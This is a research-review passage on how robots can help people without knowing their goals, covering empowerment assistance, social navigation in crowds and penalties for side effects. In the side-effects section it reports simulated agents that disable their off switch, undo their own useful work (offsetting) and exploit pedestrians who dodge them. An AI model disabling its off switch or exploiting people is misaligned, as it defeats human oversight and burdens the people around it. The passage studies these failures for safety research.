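The reward-inference helper tried to infer the cook's goal from the cook's behaviour. Effective empowerment beat it in all three kitchens, but it wasn't a very strong baseline, since the random helper also beat it in two of them. Effective empowerment raised the reward by 21% to 40% compared with the random helper.

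In one kitchen, the helper waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion to it, although a second pot was nearly full. It did this because it gave the cook's action more effect. A human helper might have filled the second pot first and served dinner sooner.

Effective empowerment also does not count options a person never uses. A helper that learned from a resident's daily routine would have no reason to keep a fire exit clear if she always left by the front door. Ordinary empowerment would count the exit if the horizon was long enough for her to reach it.

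### The same objective in a text editor

The objective requires only actions and later states, so it can also apply to writing. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) treats the text of a computer program so far as the state, and the next piece of text the person types as her action. If that piece is easy to predict, typing it gives her little influence over how the program turns out. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop when she has a decision to make.

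The researchers trained the assistant on existing programs cut off at random points. A language model estimated the probability of each continuation, and the researchers kept the longest one whose total probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 1 in 16 (about 0.06) and the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, their total probability is 0.65, so the assistant learns to write all three. If the fourth has a probability of only 0.05, the total falls to 0.03, and the assistant learns to stop before it.

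Eighteen real programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. The programmers preferred the trained assistant 78% of the time. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the untrained one's, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from the trained one. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about half as long, so the programmers may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less.

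In a separate test with a language model playing the programmer, the trained assistants raised its success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained baseline. The results with real programmers measure what they preferred, accepted and kept, so they don't show a similar gain in solved problems.

The method doesn't guess what the program is for, but it still predicts what the programmer will type next. Some text is hard to predict but unimportant, such as a variable name that doesn't affect how the program runs. A household robot that worked this way would do the next thing a resident was almost certain to do and stop when her next action was hard to predict, so it would need a good model of her habits.

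### Few tests on physical robots

Searches of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no test of goal-free empowerment assistance on a physical robot. The tests described here that involved real people used a simulated spacecraft and a text editor.

Most recent work on physical arms has tried to infer people's goals better. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), people used a game controller to empty a container with a robot arm, which adjusted its share of control as its estimate of their intent changed. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), people used an arm to pick up stationery. When they changed their minds, the robot's confidence in its predictions swung between high and low, which made it harder to help consistently.

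Two other studies come closer to the aim of leaving people in control, though neither robot maximised empowerment. In *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction*, Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of assistance for people pushing a powered wheelchair, one that suppressed the natural variation in their movements and one that preserved it. The researchers concluded that preserving the variation can support both performance and autonomy. In *GRACE* (2025), a robot handed objects to people in a way that encouraged them to use their own physical abilities. This improved their sense of agency without making the handovers less successful.

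### When extra options are useless

Goal-free help should work better than guessing the goal when a person might want many different things and her actions reveal little about which. When the goal is clear, helping with it directly should be more useful. If someone asks for the salt, for example, a robot helps more by passing it than by clearing a path to every cupboard.

Extra options can also be worthless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives an extreme example, in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to reach one. The robot can either make all four goals reachable or block them and let her operate seven unrelated switches. With the switches, she has eight choices at each step (flip one of the seven or do nothing), which gives 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the robot makes the goals reachable,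 she can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore blocks her goals and gives her the switches, because they offer more bits.

Effective empowerment would get this case right. If she acts only to reach her goals, the switches give her no influence and real help gives her 2 bits. But the measure fails in another of the paper's examples, in which a person has two possible goals and a device that has a 90% chance of delivering whichever one she pursues. Her effective empowerment is 0.9 bits. It stays at 0.9 bits if someone crosses the wires so that pursuing either goal can only bring about the other, although she then never gets what she wants. The example assumes that she doesn't learn to reverse her commands, though a real person probably would.

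Designers could leave the useless switches out of the calculation. Deciding which outcomes matter in general is easier than working out what someone wants at a given moment. A designer can safely assume that a resident cares which rooms she can enter, even without knowing which room she is heading for.

Sometimes a person wants fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options might get in the way of that decision, even if it estimated those options perfectly.

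Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that a robot pursues the person's goal when it can infer one and otherwise keeps their options open. But it is hard for the robot to tell when its inference has failed. Fu and colleagues' robot can detect that someone is moving away from everything on its list, but this check would fail for the person reaching for the spoon, because her movements fit the cup almost perfectly. The robot would be confident that she wanted the cup when it should have switched to keeping her options open.

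## Moving among people

A robot that only has to get past someone needs to know where she will be over the next few seconds and how its own movements will affect that, but not much about her goal. Positions and speeds are fairly easy to measure, which is probably why researchers have tried wordless heuristics more in navigation than anywhere else. The four common mechanisms are keeping a distance, predicting people's movements, preserving their empowerment and learning from recordings.

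### Personal distance and social forces

Protective stopping distances prevent collisions, but they don't reflect how close people like others to come. The American anthropologist Edward Hall studied this in the 1960s and divided the space around a person into four zones:

- intimate, up to about 45 cm
- personal, from 45 cm to 1.2 m, for friends and family
- social, from 1.2 m to 3.6 m, for strangers and colleagues
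- public, beyond 3.6 m

Hall based these figures on a group of Americans and stressed that they differ between cultures. A robot can apply them by giving a lower score to any path that crosses someone's personal zone. But in a narrow hallway, every path past an oncoming person comes within 1.2 m of them. People accept being this close in hallways and lifts, although they might object to it in an empty room.

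Helbing and Molnár proposed a more flexible rule in 1995. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treat a walker as if forces were acting on her. The forces stand for her own motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, so nothing is literally pushing her. Her preferred velocity w changes according to

dw/dt = F_goal + ΣF_people + ΣF_walls + ΣF_attractions + random term

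The first term pulls her towards her destination at the speed she likes:

F_goal = (v⁰e − v) / τ

Here v⁰ is her desired speed, e is the direction of her goal, v is her current velocity and τ sets how long she takes to correct a difference between her current and desired velocities. Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 m/s and a τ of 0.5 seconds. A smaller τ makes the simulated walkers more aggressive.

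The second term pushes her away from other people, and the push fades exponentially with distance. With the published settings, a stationary person r metres away produces a push of 7e^(−r/0.3) m/s², which is 0.25 m/s² at one metre and 1.3 m/s² at half a metre. The repulsive zone around a moving person is an ellipse stretched in the direction of travel, because he needs room for his next step. People outside the walker's field of view have half the effect. The third term is a similar push away from walls. The fourth draws her towards friends, street artists or shop windows and weakens as she loses interest.

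The random term covers departures from the usual rules and cases in which two choices are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Suppose a walker heads straight for a stationary person. She comes to rest about 29 cm away, where the push from the person balances the 2.7 m/s² pull toward her goal. Both forces lie along the same line, so without the random term she would stand there indefinitely.

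Helbing and Molnár simulated pedestrians who had no rules about forming lanes or taking turns. In a busy walkway 10 m wide, the pedestrians still sorted themselves into four lanes, each moving in one direction. At a narrow door, groups going opposite ways took turns. The simulations left out the model's random and attraction terms, but pedestrians entered the walkway at random positions.

A robot can calculate its own movement with the same kind of formula. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) lists force-based methods among the main ways of generating a robot's motion. The formula is quick to compute and makes the robot avoid people gradually instead of stopping suddenly. But it mostly reacts to where people are now, and its settings describe how much room pedestrians give one another, when they may want a different amount from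 a robot.

### The freezing robot problem

Another approach is to predict where people will go and plan a path around them. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) notes that nearly every study of robots navigating among people before 2010 worked this way.

Predictions of where people will walk quickly become less certain. Someone who walks at 1.3 m/s could be anywhere within 3.9 m after three seconds, so a dozen people in a cafeteria could reach most of the floor in that time. If the robot has to avoid everywhere they might be, it may find no safe path and stop, or make pointless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the "freezing robot" problem.

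Trautman and Krause argued that the problem had little to do with the individual predictions or their uncertainty. In a dense crowd, many gaps open only because people make room for one another. A robot that predicts everyone's path without accounting for its own presence will miss those gaps, however accurate its predictions are.

Their solution was to predict the robot and the people together. The model starts with the probability of each agent's path on its own, then reduces the probability of any combination in which two agents come too close:

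p(all paths) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …

The factor ψ is a product of terms, one for each pair of agents at each moment. Each term is 1 − αe^(−d/2h²), where d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strictly the margin applies. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, and calculates again.

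If a robot chooses the most probable combination of its own and a person's movements, both give way. Suppose the two are heading for each other and need 60 cm of sideways clearance. If each one's sideways deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 cm, both shifting by 30 cm is 2.7 times as probable as the robot alone shifting by 60 cm. The robot therefore moves over by 30 cm and expects the person to do the same.

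Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this with a wheeled robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The diners were unscripted, though signs at the door warned them about the robot and the filming. The robot had to travel 6 m between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. An operator stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the researchers counted those runs as unsafe.

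| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts people as if they won't react to the robot | 126 | 63% |
| Assumes both sides give way | 89 | 28% |
| Assumes both sides give way, and learns where diners tend to go | 108 | 19% |

The planner that predicted no reaction from people tended to make the robot creep along the walls, where it could not move precisely enough to avoid hitting them. A simpler planner that only slowed down or stopped was always safe, but it made no progress above about 0.5 people per square metre. Both planners that predicted cooperation consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre. Six human operators driving the robot by remote control did better than every automatic planner at every crowd density.

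These are the strongest results for any mechanism in this section because they come from a physical robot moving through a real crowd. The researchers completed 488 runs over about three months. An operator stayed within a few metres for safety, which probably affected how people behaved, but the operator was present for all the planners.

The solution also relies on people to do part of the work. That is reasonable when everyone can step aside easily, but the model would need to allow for people who may not be able to, such as someone on crutches or carrying a full tray. People also have to notice the robot. Diners in a crowd hardly noticed the first version, which was a laptop and a camera on a wheeled base. The researchers gave it camera arms, a head with a tablet for a face, and a sun hat, and people responded well.

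### Showing which way the robot is going

People can cooperate with a robot only if they can tell what it is about to do. Trautman and colleagues found that a motionless robot is hard to interpret, because it could be switched off or waiting for someone. Their planner kept the robot turning on the spot to look for a way through. One diner worked out what the robot was doing and moved around with it, always staying in front, which the researchers called the "robot dance".

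Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013) distinguishes two properties. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, and *legible* if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out from the motion. Their experiments confirmed that the two can conflict. If a robot reaches for the right-hand of two objects, the straight path is predictable, but for the first half of the movement it may look much like a path to the left-hand object. A path that swings out to the right reveals the goal sooner.

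The robot finds such a path by estimating how probable each goal would seem to an observer who has seen only the start of the movement. It then chooses a path that makes the true goal seem probable early on. Jonnavittula and Losey's joystick robot used the same reasoning in reverse, learning more from a person's exaggerated push than from a direct one.

Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its intention clearer only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) restricted how far a path could depart from what people expect. In studies with novice users, legibility increased within that limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people were less confident that they knew the robot's intention.

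The laundry robot could apply the same idea by moving towards one wall while the resident is still several metres away, or by changing its heading clearly instead of drifting. Either would show her which side it had chosen, but the robot still wouldn't know whether she would have chosen the same side.

### Human empowerment as a reward

A robot that expects people to make way can learn to take advantage of them. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) used human empowerment to discourage this.

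Their program draws a grid around each person and records which cells contain a neighbour and how fast that neighbour is moving. Neural networks then estimate how strongly the person's choice of velocity affects what her grid will look like one step later. If she is hemmed in, her choice makes less difference. During training, the robot receives

reward = 0.75 × human empowerment + 0.25 × navigation reward

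The hand-written navigation reward gives the robot 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision, and a smaller penalty for coming within 20 cm of someone. The robot therefore learns how to behave around people from this reward as well as from empowerment.

Van der Heiden and colleagues trained the robot in a simulator with five people crossing its path. The people moved according to ORCA, a standard method in which each agent shares the effort of avoiding collisions. Over 500 test runs, the researchers compared their robot with one that used ORCA and three that had learned by trial and error.

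| Robot | Reached goal | Collisions | Robot's travel time | Rate of coming within 10 cm of someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 99% | 0% | 12.3 s | 0% |
| CADRL | 94% | 3.5% | 10.8 s | 10% |
| LSTM-RL | 98% | 2.2% | 11.3 s | 5% |
| SARL | 99% | 0.2% | 10.6 s | 3% |
| Human empowerment | 99% | 0.1% | 10.9 s | 3% |

On these standard measures, the empowerment robot was about as good as SARL, the best of the learned alternatives. The difference in collisions is too small to draw a conclusion from 500 runs, but the effect on other people was much clearer. The next comparison includes a robot that the simulated people could not detect, so it had to avoid them without their help.

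| Robot | People's travel time | Average separation | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible to people | 9.1 s | 0.85 m | 0.73 m/s³ |
| SARL | 10.7 s | 0.41 m | 0.77 m/s³ |
| Human empowerment | 9.1 s | 0.43 m | 0.51 m/s³ |

(Jerk is how abruptly the acceleration changes, so a low value means smooth movement.)

People took as long to reach their goals with the empowerment robot as they did when they couldn't detect a robot at all. With SARL they took 1.6 seconds longer. SARL had learned that people would dodge it, so it went straight for its goal, and people lost time getting out of its way. In one example, SARL arrived while three of the five people were still walking. The empowerment robot waited for people to pass, and all five had reached their destinations by the time it arrived. On average, it took 0.3 seconds longer than SARL to reach its goal.

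The separation figures show why distance is a poor measure of how appropriately a robot behaves. The two robots came almost equally close to people, within what Hall would call the intimate zone, but only one of them delayed anybody, because of when and where it came close.

Thirty people also took part, using the simulator rather than meeting a physical robot. Each steered one walker across the robot's path, then rated the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot got the highest ratings, and the overall difference between the three robots was statistically significant.

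The main weakness is the simulated crowd. Trautman and colleagues had tried an earlier relative of ORCA in their cafeteria and abandoned it, partly because real people don't choose their velocities the way it assumes. Van der Heiden and colleagues' simulation also contained no furniture or other fixed objects, and they left the effect of those objects on people to future work. The result is good evidence that the reward makes a robot more considerate among agents that dodge reliably, but it doesn't show how the robot would behave in a hallway with one hesitant resident.

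### Human empowerment as a yardstick

Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, used human empowerment to evaluate robots rather than to train them. They ran each of four navigation methods 500 times in a modified version of the same simulator. The robot and the people, all simulated, started around a circle and crossed to the opposite side.

| Method | Reached goal without colliding |
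|---|---|
| SAC, a general trial-and-error learner | 99% |
| ORCA, with no safety margin | 45.6% |
| SARL | 44% |
| Straight line at constant speed | 5% |

Average human empowerment fell as people approached the crowded centre and recovered afterwards. It also fell as the researchers added more people. SAC and the straight-line robot each differed significantly from all the other methods. In one run, a conventional discomfort score stayed at zero until someone came too close, then jumped. Empowerment declined gradually beforehand, so it could show a problem building up.

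That is useful, but a metric also has to give better scores to better behaviour, and the evidence for this is weaker. A run ended as soon as the robot collided with someone, so the average empowerment score leaves out whatever would have followed. Baddam and colleagues acknowledge that robots with low success rates could therefore still get high scores. People in their crowds would also have lost empowerment at the centre without any robot, because they were in one another's way. A comparison with runs where the robot's place in the circle was left empty would have shown how much of the loss the robot caused.

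The two studies also measured different things. Van der Heiden and colleagues adjusted the modelled human policy to increase the mutual information, as the definition of empowerment requires. Baddam and colleagues trained theirs to imitate the simulated people's recorded actions, so their figure is closer to effective empowerment. They recommend user studies to test whether the measure matches what people consider socially acceptable.

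### Learning from recorded movement

The fourth mechanism copies what people do. Trautman and colleagues used a simple form of it in the cafeteria. They divided the floor into cells, recorded how long diners lingered in each one, and grouped the busiest cells into likely destinations. They also learned how often people went from one destination to another and how long the trip took. The robot could then predict where someone leaving one spot would probably go, even though it had no information about pizza or soda.

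Adding these destinations reduced unsafe runs from 28% to 19% but didn't noticeably speed the robot up. Assuming that the robot and people both give way had made a larger difference. A robot would also have to collect new recordings in every building, and again whenever a destination such as the pizza counter moved.

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program looks for the preferences that would make the recorded paths a sensible choice. It might start with a list of features, such as path length, distance from other people and sharpness of turns. It then adjusts the weight of each feature in a path's score until the best-scoring paths resemble the recorded ones. The robot can use the same weights to plan its own path or to predict people's paths and stay out of them. Trautman and colleagues considered some of this work the most promising alternative to their own, but the experiments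 they knew of used either simulations or one scripted person crossing paths with one robot.

In *imitation learning*, a network learns from recordings to give the same command that a person gave in the same situation. The recordings can come from operators who drive the robot by remote control. Unlike recordings of pedestrians, these show how people react to the actual robot and contain commands that it can carry out. The cafeteria operators outperformed every planner, so they would have been good teachers. But van der Heiden and colleagues point out that learning from demonstrations takes a great deal of data because people move so unpredictably.

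Copying people also reproduces habits such as cutting corners and pushing through groups. Baddam and colleagues question whether robots should aim to copy human movement perfectly. People in a hospital would probably not welcome a heavy robot that walked like a hurried commuter.

### Two walkers who meet head-on

Suppose the laundry robot and the resident meet in the middle of a corridor three cells wide. The robot is two cells in front of her. If it stays there, she can reach 10 cells within two steps, which gives her 3.32 bits of empowerment. If it moves one cell to either side, she can reach 11 cells, or 3.46 bits. A robot that maximises human empowerment therefore steps aside, but left and right give the same score.

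The choice of side still matters, because if one walker moves to their own right and the other to their own left, they are face to face again. When both choose at random, they block each other half the time, and after three attempts one pair in eight is still blocked.

When a robot and a person meet head-on, the robot can avoid blocking her without knowing which side people there usually keep to. It can move to one side early and visibly, so that she has time to take the other, or it can stop and let her choose. Either works for a single meeting. But if people in the building keep right, and the robot's program settles ties by taking the first action on a list, which happens to be "left", the robot will start every encounter on the wrong side.

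The robot can reduce these clashes by observing which way people move. If it has recorded 100 meetings in which 90 people moved to their right, and the resident behaves like the people it recorded, it can expect to clash with her one time in 10 if it moves to its own right and nine times in 10 if it moves to its left.

However, putting this habit into the forward model doesn't help if the robot calculates ordinary human empowerment, which depends on what she *could* do. Suppose she can step left, step right or stay, and the robot will block one side. She can end up in two places whichever side it blocks, so her empowerment is always 1 bit.

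Effective empowerment takes a person's habits into account. Suppose a person steps right 80% of the time, steps left 10% and stays put 10%. If the robot blocks her left side, she moves right 80% of the time and stays put the other 20%, which gives 0.72 bits. If it blocks her right side, she moves left 10% of the time and stays put the other 90%, which gives 0.47 bits. The robot chooses the higher value, so it leaves her right side free. The formula contains nothing about sides, so the custom comes entirely from the recordings of her behaviour.

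A robot may not need the recordings in a busy corridor. If people have already formed lanes, a robot that follows social forces will tend to join the lane going its way, and so keep to the same side as the people in it. It has less information about which side to take when it meets one person in an otherwise empty hallway.

Recordings show what people do but not why. If everyone in one corridor keeps right because a water cooler stands on the left, a robot that learns from recordings of them might keep right in a corridor where people keep left. It also wouldn't know what to do when a sign temporarily reverses the direction. A robot can use a structural heuristic to work out that somebody has to give way, and often who has more room to do it. But it needs evidence about the people around it to know which of two equally good solutions they expect.

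A robot could work out some customs from physical facts. When a lift is full, nobody can get in until somebody gets out, so the custom of letting people out first follows from the space available. The space doesn't determine who gets in next, since two people waiting at the door may be equally well placed to enter even though one of them arrived first.

### How researchers test social navigation

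Most tests count how often a robot reaches its goal, how long it takes and how often it hits someone. Baddam and colleagues list several further measures:

- how much distance the robot keeps
- how far it makes pedestrians slow down or change course
- how well observers can anticipate its path
- how comfortable people say they feel
- whether it follows norms such as walking on the correct side of a hallway

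These measures can disagree, as they did for SARL, which was fast and rarely hit anyone but delayed the people around it. The last measure also requires somebody to tell the evaluators which side is correct. Möller, Furnari and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* that "correct" motion around people is hard to define because people react differently to the same robot.

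Simulated scores depend heavily on the set-up. SARL reached its goal in 99% of van der Heiden and colleagues' runs but in only 44% of Baddam and colleagues' runs, although both groups used versions of the same simulator. Such scores are useful for comparing robots within one study, but they are a poor guide to how often a robot would succeed in a particular building.

Singamaneni and colleagues propose four requirements for a socially aware robot. It should put people's safety first, avoid disturbing or confusing them, show where it intends to go, and resolve conflicts considerately, even if this hinders its own task somewhat. They found most research covers the first three. The fourth is harder because the robot has to work out what people intend and negotiate with them, as it would in the head-on meeting.

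Companies face the same difficulty when they put robots into ordinary buildings. NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes the "1784" building in Korea as a large real-world testbed. The service robots there currently use their own lifts. The company's researchers are studying how the robots could share lifts with people, which requires precise timing and some negotiation over who gets in.

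## Leaving the surroundings as people arranged them

The laundry robot could make way for the resident perfectly and still kick over the vase. A broken vase is a *side effect*, a change to the surroundings that the task did not require. Designers can forbid the side effects they think of, but a home contains too many objects for them to list every possible one.

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups tried to find a general way to make robots leave things alone without telling them which things matter. Most penalised the robot for changing what it would be able to do later. Another group had the robot look at a room and infer what people had been careful about.

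### Counting what the robot can no longer reach

Krakovna and colleagues measure a side effect by the states it puts out of the robot's reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = highest expected value of γᴺ

Here N is the number of steps the robot takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, time doesn't matter, and R is the robot's best chance of ever getting to y.

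*Relative reachability* then compares the robot's current state s with a baseline state b, the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing:

penalty = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability, and gains for one state don't cancel losses for another. The robot subtracts β times the penalty from its task reward, where β is a weight the designers choose.

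Suppose a robot can stand in four positions and a vase is either whole or broken, which makes eight states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all eight, since it could break the vase later. Once it breaks the vase, it can reach only the four states with a broken vase. Without discounting, four of the eight terms in the sum are 1 and the rest are 0, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Walking around the vase adds no penalty, because the robot can walk back. With discounting, each step adds a small penalty, because some positions are now further away.

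Some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, so Krakovna and colleagues penalize such changes instead of banning them. With a suitable β, the reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

An older rule penalised a robot only for losing the ability to return to its starting state, so breaking one vase incurred the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability increases the penalty with each broken vase, but by less each time. With many vases, breaking the first adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, because each one halves the number of states still within reach. The tenth adds less than 0.001, so the penalty does little to stop a robot that has already broken nine vases from breaking another.

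The researchers compared the two rules on a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds that each have a visible reward and a hidden safety score. A box blocks the robot's way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Either push makes the exact starting state unreachable, so under the older rule the robot had no reason to take the longer route and pushed the box into the corner. Under relative reachability, it took the longer route.

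### Choosing the baseline

The penalty depends heavily on what the robot compares its current state with. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it gives the robot a reason to prevent changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, every state in which the sushi exists is out of reach. A robot that used relative reachability with this baseline took the dish off the belt, and a home robot might similarly take away a resident's food.

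One solution is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot loses nothing by leaving it alone. However, this baseline can make a robot undo its own useful work. In another test, the robot earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so it counted as a deviation for as long as it stayed intact. With discounting, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

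Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a third baseline, which is what would happen if the robot did nothing at the current step, given everything it has done so far. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it in a later version of their paper. With this baseline, the robot is penalized once, when it lifts the vase, so it has no reason to put it back. To catch delayed damage, such as placing a vase on a belt that will drop it later, the robot simulates doing nothing for several more steps from both the state after its action and the baseline state, then compares the results.

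This stepwise baseline also misses some delayed damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once it is outside, the baseline of doing nothing already includes the broken vase, so the robot has no reason to go back and shut the door.

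They therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the task, the choice that led to offsetting in the earlier tests. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both cancel an earlier action. People want the door closed but don't want the vase put back, and it is hard to see how a formula could distinguish the two unless it accounts for what the task was for.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash within seconds. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty. They define doing nothing as equivalent to being switched off for a moment, so a humanoid that needs its motors to stay upright would have the same problem. Its designers would have to choose a more sensible default, such as standing still, and that choice depends on the machine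 and the situation.

The 2020 paper also explains why reachability should matter. People will probably want the robot to do something else later in the same place, and a broken vase rules out every future task that needs the vase. The researchers rewarded the robot for keeping future tasks possible, but only those that would have been possible if it had done nothing. An exact version of this method avoided all side effects in the tests it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. On that puzzle, a neural-network approximation caused an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for a robot without this incentive.

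### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues' method, *attainable utility preservation*, replaces the list of states with a set of extra goals. The robot never pursues these goals. It only estimates how well it could pursue each one after an action, and compares that with how well it could do so after doing nothing:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

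R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the total discounted reward the robot could expect if it pursued goal i from then on, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two extra goals, and doing nothing would leave the robot able to score 10 on one and 6 on the other. Pushing a box would change these scores to 4 and 8. The changes add up to 6 + 2 = 8, which is half of the 16 points available after doing nothing. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the robot's reward falls by about 0.34.

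The goals can be random. Turner and colleagues made each goal by assigning a random reward to every state, and five such goals were enough to prevent side effects. They argue that this works because the ability to achieve one goal is linked to the ability to achieve many others. For example, a box stuck in a corner makes almost any goal involving that box harder to achieve.

The formula counts gains in what the robot could achieve as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling its off switch. If the robot is about to be switched off, disabling the switch greatly increases what it could achieve. Turner and colleagues tested this choice and others in five grids. In the table, a tick means that the robot achieved the best outcome.

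| Method | Leaves box out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off switch working | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets pallet reach person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Full method | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Penalty on losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Never-acted baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

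Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for using goals instead of states. The full method also had a perfect forward model and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch.

Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can discourage a robot from making desirable changes. If the laundry robot unlocked a storeroom at the resident's request, it would be penalised for gaining access to new places.

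The stronger reason to use goals is that they require less computation. Relative reachability compares every state with every other. A room with 1,000 robot positions and 20 objects that are each whole or broken has about a billion states, so there are about 10¹⁸ pairs to compare. With attainable utility preservation, the robot needs only one set of estimates per goal.

### Larger worlds

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test, a game in which living cells grow and die on a large grid and an agent can disturb them just by coming close. Its developers thought that side-effect penalties needed further research before they could work in worlds this large and changeable.

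About six months later, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) made attainable utility preservation work there with a single extra goal. The agent first explored at random, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the extra goal. The researchers then compared the agent with one that had learned the same way but without a penalty.

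In the easiest task, the penalised agent's side-effect score was 28% of the other agent's. Where new cells kept appearing at random, its score was 39% of the other agent's, and it earned 11% more reward. The penalty worked less well in the remaining two tasks. It removed only a quarter of the side effects in one and 37% in the other, where the agent also earned less reward. When the researchers increased λ too far, the agent stopped moving.

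They also tried penalising every cell that differed from its starting condition. This prevented more side effects than their own method in two of the tasks where little changed by itself. Where new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. A kitchen with people in it is more like these tasks, because it also keeps changing without the robot.

Choosing λ by trial and error is a poor fit for a home robot because its errors can break things. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. A household could accept that guarantee for chipped plates, but it offers little reassurance about fires, because a low average rate can still include one.

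Other recent work applies the old tests to software agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the AI Safety Gridworlds to language models as text, without telling them the goal or what counts as safe. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the box puzzle alongside tasks such as moving a database. In its version of the puzzle, the corner route has a visible score of 45 but a true score of 35, while the safe route scores 43 on both. For the safe route to score higher than the corner route on the visible measure, a penalty must therefore deduct over two points more from the corner route than from the safe one.

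### Inferring preferences from a room

Side-effect penalties treat all lost options alike, whether or not anyone wanted them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that people have usually lived in a room before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase is still standing where people often walk, they have probably taken care not to break it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a carpet without footprints, which suggests people have been walking around it.

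Shah and colleagues' robot works backwards from a single look at the room:

1. It describes each state by a few features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that the person gives each feature a positive or negative weight.
2. For a given set of weights, it considers everything the person might have done over the last T steps and how likely she would have been to do it.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as it is now.
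4. It adjusts the weights to make that total as large as possible.
5. It adds the inferred weights to those for its own task, and plans with the sum.

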